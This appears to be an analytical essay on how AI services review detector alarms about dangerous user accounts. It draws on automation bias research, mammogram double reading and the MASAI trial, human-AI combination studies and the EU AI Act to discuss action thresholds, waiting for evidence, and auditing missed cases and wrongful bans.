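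Reviewers can follow a machine's mistakes even when they are experienced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, though experience reduced the effect. The same paper cites a study in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Improving a detector can therefore make reviewers more dependent on it.

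A service can reduce this influence by hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies such a procedure. A person and an AI system decide separately, their decision stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. In a reanalysis of six sets of existing decisions about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The paper's calculations also show that the advantage shrinks as the person and the machine make more of the same mistakes.

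Overall accuracy is a poor guide when real cases are rare, so it helps to calculate how the procedure would sort the 100,094 flagged accounts. If the second model and both reviewers all make independent errors, the procedure keeps 92 of the 95 dangerous accounts along with about 1,200 harmless ones, for a precision of 7%. But it takes 238 people to read every flagged account. Using the model as a filter in front of one reviewer takes 21 people and gives a precision of 13%, but it keeps only 77 dangerous accounts. The better choice depends on whether keeping 15 more dangerous accounts justifies employing 217 more people.

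An employer's confirmation that the user is a virologist and a report from somebody who knows the user are both independent of the detector's mistakes. Payment details can also help. If 20% of dangerous accounts and 1% of flagged harmless accounts paid with a stolen card, a stolen card multiplies the odds that a flagged account is dangerous by 20, slightly more than a good reviewer's confirmation does.

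Reviewers get no independent evidence from a language model's summary of the flagged conversation, a second reading of the same excerpt, or repeated alarms about the same research project. The user's own explanation is only partly independent, because a dangerous user has a reason to lie.

### A threshold for each action

The cost rule for acting on an alarm compares an action with doing nothing. A service that can warn, restrict, ban or report a user should compare each action with the next milder one, and choose the stronger action when

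p > extra harm if harmless / (extra harm if harmless + extra harm prevented if dangerous)

Suppose a dangerous user whom nobody stops will do 100 units of harm. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Action | Harm to a harmless user | Harm prevented if the user is dangerous | Threshold | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | One reviewer confirms (1.7%) |
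| Temporary limit on risky features | 1 | 65 | 1.6% | One reviewer confirms (1.7%) |
| Ban | 6 | 85 | 20% | Two independent reviewers confirm (24%) |
| Ban and police report | 50 | 96 | 80% | A third independent confirmation (85%) |

For a ban, the extra harm to a harmless user is 5 units and the extra harm prevented is 20, so the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. The temporary limit only just passes, because each week it would cause about 5,000 units of harm to harmless users and prevent about 5,600 units of harm by dangerous ones.

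The threshold for a police report is high because the ban has already prevented most of the harm, which is plausible if the person needs the service to do damage. If the danger is a planned shooting, a ban and a temporary limit may prevent almost nothing, and the threshold for a report falls to about 34%. The service therefore needs separate thresholds for different dangers as well as different actions.

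An action also does less harm if the service can reverse it quickly. If a good appeals process halved the average harm of a wrongful ban from 6 units to 3, the threshold for banning would fall from 20% to 9%. Warnings are easy to take back, but they could be counterproductive because a dangerous user who receives one learns that somebody has noticed.

### Acting now or waiting for another signal

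A service may do better to wait if more evidence is on its way. Take an account that two reviewers have confirmed, with a 24% chance of being dangerous, and suppose that a third independent check will be ready tomorrow. The check confirms 90% of dangerous accounts and 5% of harmless ones, and the service will ban the user only if it does. Write h for the harm that a dangerous user would do during the day. The expected costs are

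ban now: 0.76 × 6 ≈ 4.6

wait: 0.24 × 0.10 × 85 + 0.76 × 0.05 × 6 + 0.24 × 0.90 × h ≈ 2.3 + 0.22h

Waiting does harm in three ways. The check wrongly clears some dangerous users, it wrongly confirms some harmless users as dangerous, and dangerous users do harm before they are banned. Waiting does less total harm if h is below about 11 units.

If the figure is 15, waiting leads to a loss of about 5.5, and an immediate ban is better. But the service could impose the temporary limit for the day. The limit prevents 65% of the harm, and the total loss is about 4, including the burden on harmless users. Waiting with the limit is then better than either banning now or waiting without it. This comparison doesn't apply if the service would take the same action whatever the check found, because the check could not improve the decision.

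*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out the best waiting time for computer networks, where hackers are so rare that acting on every signal would be costly. The exact solution uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from future decisions, and is hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a "myopic" policy that is simpler to apply. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the exact one. It performed better than two common alternatives, the "Bayes policy" and "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

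Counting strikes treats three alarms in an hour the same as three in a year, even though a long gap between alarms is evidence that the user is harmless.

A reviewer can also look for the next signal instead of waiting for it. *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) describes a system that estimates how far an attacker may have got and gives an analyst the alerts whose investigation would most help determine whether an attack is under way. The system updates its estimate after each answer and reports an attack only when the evidence passes a threshold.

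In simulations, this approach detected attacks up to 79% sooner than a fixed order of priority did, with a similar time between false detections. No real analysts took part. In the model, analysts can investigate the same alert again, and every investigation has the same chance of error, regardless of earlier mistakes. But someone who misreads a log once may well misread it the same way the next day.

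### Planted images at airport checkpoints

Airports test X-ray screeners while they work. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and records whether the screener spots it. The planted images counteract the prevalence effect by making threats appear more often. They also give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. Many airports follow an EU rule under which screeners who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

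Planting threat images works only if they look real. Researchers asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images, with at least 12 screeners rating each one. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 34% had either a visible fault, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats placed on loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. The airport's screeners had found 88% of planted threats in their ordinary work, and may have spotted some of them by their faults. But the raters had just had an hour's introduction to such faults, so they probably noticed more of them than a busy screener would.

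Scores on planted images are still useful. Researchers at a European airport analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a fairly reliable score if the images were hard enough. The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

The account service could plant ten cases a week among each reviewer's 480 alarms, which would require about four more reviewers. After ten weeks, a reviewer who had caught 88 of the 100 planted cases would have a true catch rate between about 80% and 93%. That range is narrow enough to identify a very poor reviewer but not to rank the good ones.

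Some planted cases should be harmless accounts that look dangerous. OpenAI's test of its reviewers had none. Realism also matters more here than in airport screening, because each reviewer would see a real dangerous account only about once every two weeks, and planted ones would outnumber real ones by more than 20 to 1. A reviewer who learned to recognise the planted cases could ignore the real ones and still score almost perfectly.

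### Second readers of mammograms

European breast screening services usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports the results for 99,013 mammograms from 2013 to 2015, with two years of follow-up for recalled women. Neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 were diagnosed with cancer. The second reader added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more diagnoses.

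The second reader therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 13%, but added 530 false alarms, or 6.5 for each extra cancer. Each extra cancer also took about 1,200 additional readings. Precision hardly changed (21.0% with one reader and 19.7% with both).

Among the ten million accounts, by contrast, a second reviewer greatly raised precision but lost real cases. The results differ because the verdicts were combined differently. In the mammogram study the second reader could add recalls that the first had not made, while an account remains under suspicion only if both reviewers confirm it. Berger and colleagues call it a "polyarchy" when one yes is enough and a "hierarchy" when everyone must say yes. A service that announces a second reviewer without saying what happens when the two disagree has left out the rule that determines which mistakes become rarer.

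British breast screening services send disagreements between two readers to a third. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that this arbitration reduces recalls with little loss of detected cancers, and that readers who work blind recall more women and find more cancers than readers who can see a colleague's opinion. But British reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's opinion, and European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding. Account reviewers will also be tempted to look if they can easily open a colleague's verdict.

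### The MASAI trial

Radiologists are scarce, so screening services have long wanted software to take over some of the second readings. Results for older software were mixed. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviews a British study of 6,111 examinations in which one reader with software recalled more women than two readers did (6.1% versus 5.0%) without finding more cancers.

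The largest test of the newer approach is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

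The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

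The trial was designed to show that AI support didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

The improvement in recall is statistically stronger but needs careful interpretation. Recall is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to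 tell these cases apart.

Even with these reservations, MASAI is much better evidence than most review systems have. The radiologists did less work without raising more false alarms, and the researchers followed up the women the radiologists had cleared. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. Screening also finds breast cancer in six or seven women per 1,000, so it is hundreds of times more common than a dangerous account in the example.

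### When a person makes the machine worse

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, so it didn't test whether the AI would have done better by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, with 370 comparisons, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

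When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from one earlier study show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

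In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right. This hypothesis fits both tasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis* to cover newer, generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second finding rests on only the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

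Results were better in experiments where the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause, but it is consistent with the math of combining evidence, in which a second judgment adds more when it is independent of the first. A reviewer who only rereads a conversation the model has already classified is repeating the model's task.

None of this justifies letting a detector ban people by itself. Most of the experiments involved tasks much less lopsided than a search for one account in 100,000, and a detector with a precision of 0.1% clearly needs human review. But a service should compare its reviewers with the model alone on the same cases, as well as with people working without the model. Otherwise, it could miss that the reviewers are making a good model worse.

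### Two people under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, because students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events the system didn't announce.

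The article's fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match could do particularly serious harm in those fields.

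"Separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't just endorse the first one's opinion. But the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that both people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the person operating the system. The article also doesn't require them to use different evidence. If each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches and their errors are independent, one false match in 400 gets past both, but if a strong resemblance fools them both in the same cases, one in 20 does. An organisation could satisfy the two-person rule in either situation, so it would have to measure how often both people make the same mistake to know how much protection the rule provides.

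### Estimating missed cases

The most direct way to find missed cases is to examine a random sample of the accounts that nobody suspected. If a share q of them is dangerous, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the service needs

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / q

| Cases sampled | Share that are dangerous | Sample needed | Weeks of work for one reviewer |
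|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring alarms that nobody read | 1 in 4,200 | 12,600 | 26 |
| Alarms that the first reviewer dismissed | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63 |
| Accounts that the detector didn't flag | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 12,500 |

Sampling without repeats would reduce the last figure to about 4.5 million, which is still far too many for people to read. A smaller sample would leave the detector's recall very uncertain. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged accounts and found no dangerous ones, the rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or nearly 3,000 dangerous accounts among the 9.9 million. Recall could then be as low as 3%.

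Estimating how many cases were missed also takes more rereading than finding one. For an estimate accurate to within about 20%, reviewers need to find around 100 missed cases. The first reviewer dismisses about 9.5 dangerous accounts a week, so the service would have to reread every dismissal for more than ten weeks. It can reread fewer by sampling heavily from dismissals with high scores and lightly from the rest, then weighting each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Without the light sample, the service would be assuming that the detector's scores are right.

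To find cases the detector missed, the service needs evidence from outside the review step. MASAI could count interval cancers because women developed symptoms and saw a doctor whatever the radiologists had said. The equivalent for accounts is a report from a victim, the police or another company. Such reports reveal some misses, but only among cases that caused visible harm.

A second detector that works differently gives another estimate, by a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one detector finds 95 dangerous accounts, the other finds 80, and 76 are on both lists, the estimated total is

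95 × 80 / 76 = 100

which implies that the first detector missed five. The method assumes independent errors. If both detectors find the easy cases and overlook the hard ones, the lists will overlap more. With 79 accounts in common, the estimate falls to 96, and four of the five missed accounts disappear from the calculation.

### Rereading verdicts and unappealed bans

Blind re-review measures how consistent the reviewers are. The service gives a second reviewer a mix of confirmed and dismissed cases, without the earlier verdicts or the detector's scores. High agreement can occur by chance when real cases are rare, because two reviewers who each dismissed 95% of accounts at random would agree about 90% of the time.

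The confirmed cases are more informative. In the example, the first reviewer confirms about 5,085 accounts, and an independent second reviewer should confirm only about 327 of them, or 6%. If the second confirmed 60%, nearly all of the agreement would be shared mistakes, because only 85.5 of the 5,085 accounts are dangerous. Managers might still be pleased with the consistency, and a service that doesn't know its base rate couldn't detect the problem from agreement alone. This is another reason to check some cases against outside evidence.

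Wrongful bans are much easier to estimate than missed dangers, since they are probably far less rare among bans than dangerous users are among accounts. To estimate a share s to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of

n ≈ 3.84 × s × (1 − s) / e²

If about 5% of bans are wrongful and a margin of error of one percentage point is acceptable, the sample must include about 1,800 bans. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 900 hours, or a week of work for 23 people.

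A much smaller audit could have resolved most of the uncertainty about how many of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 were wrongful. Under different plausible assumptions about appeals, the estimated share ranged from 0.8% to 7.4%. A random sample of 300 bans would contain about two mistakes at the lower rate and 22 at the higher. The sample has to include bans that nobody appealed, which are most of them.

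The auditors also need more information than the original reviewers had. An auditor who looked only at Mark's photographs would probably have agreed with Google's reviewers. For at least part of the sample, somebody with the authority to restore accounts should write to the banned users and ask what they were doing.
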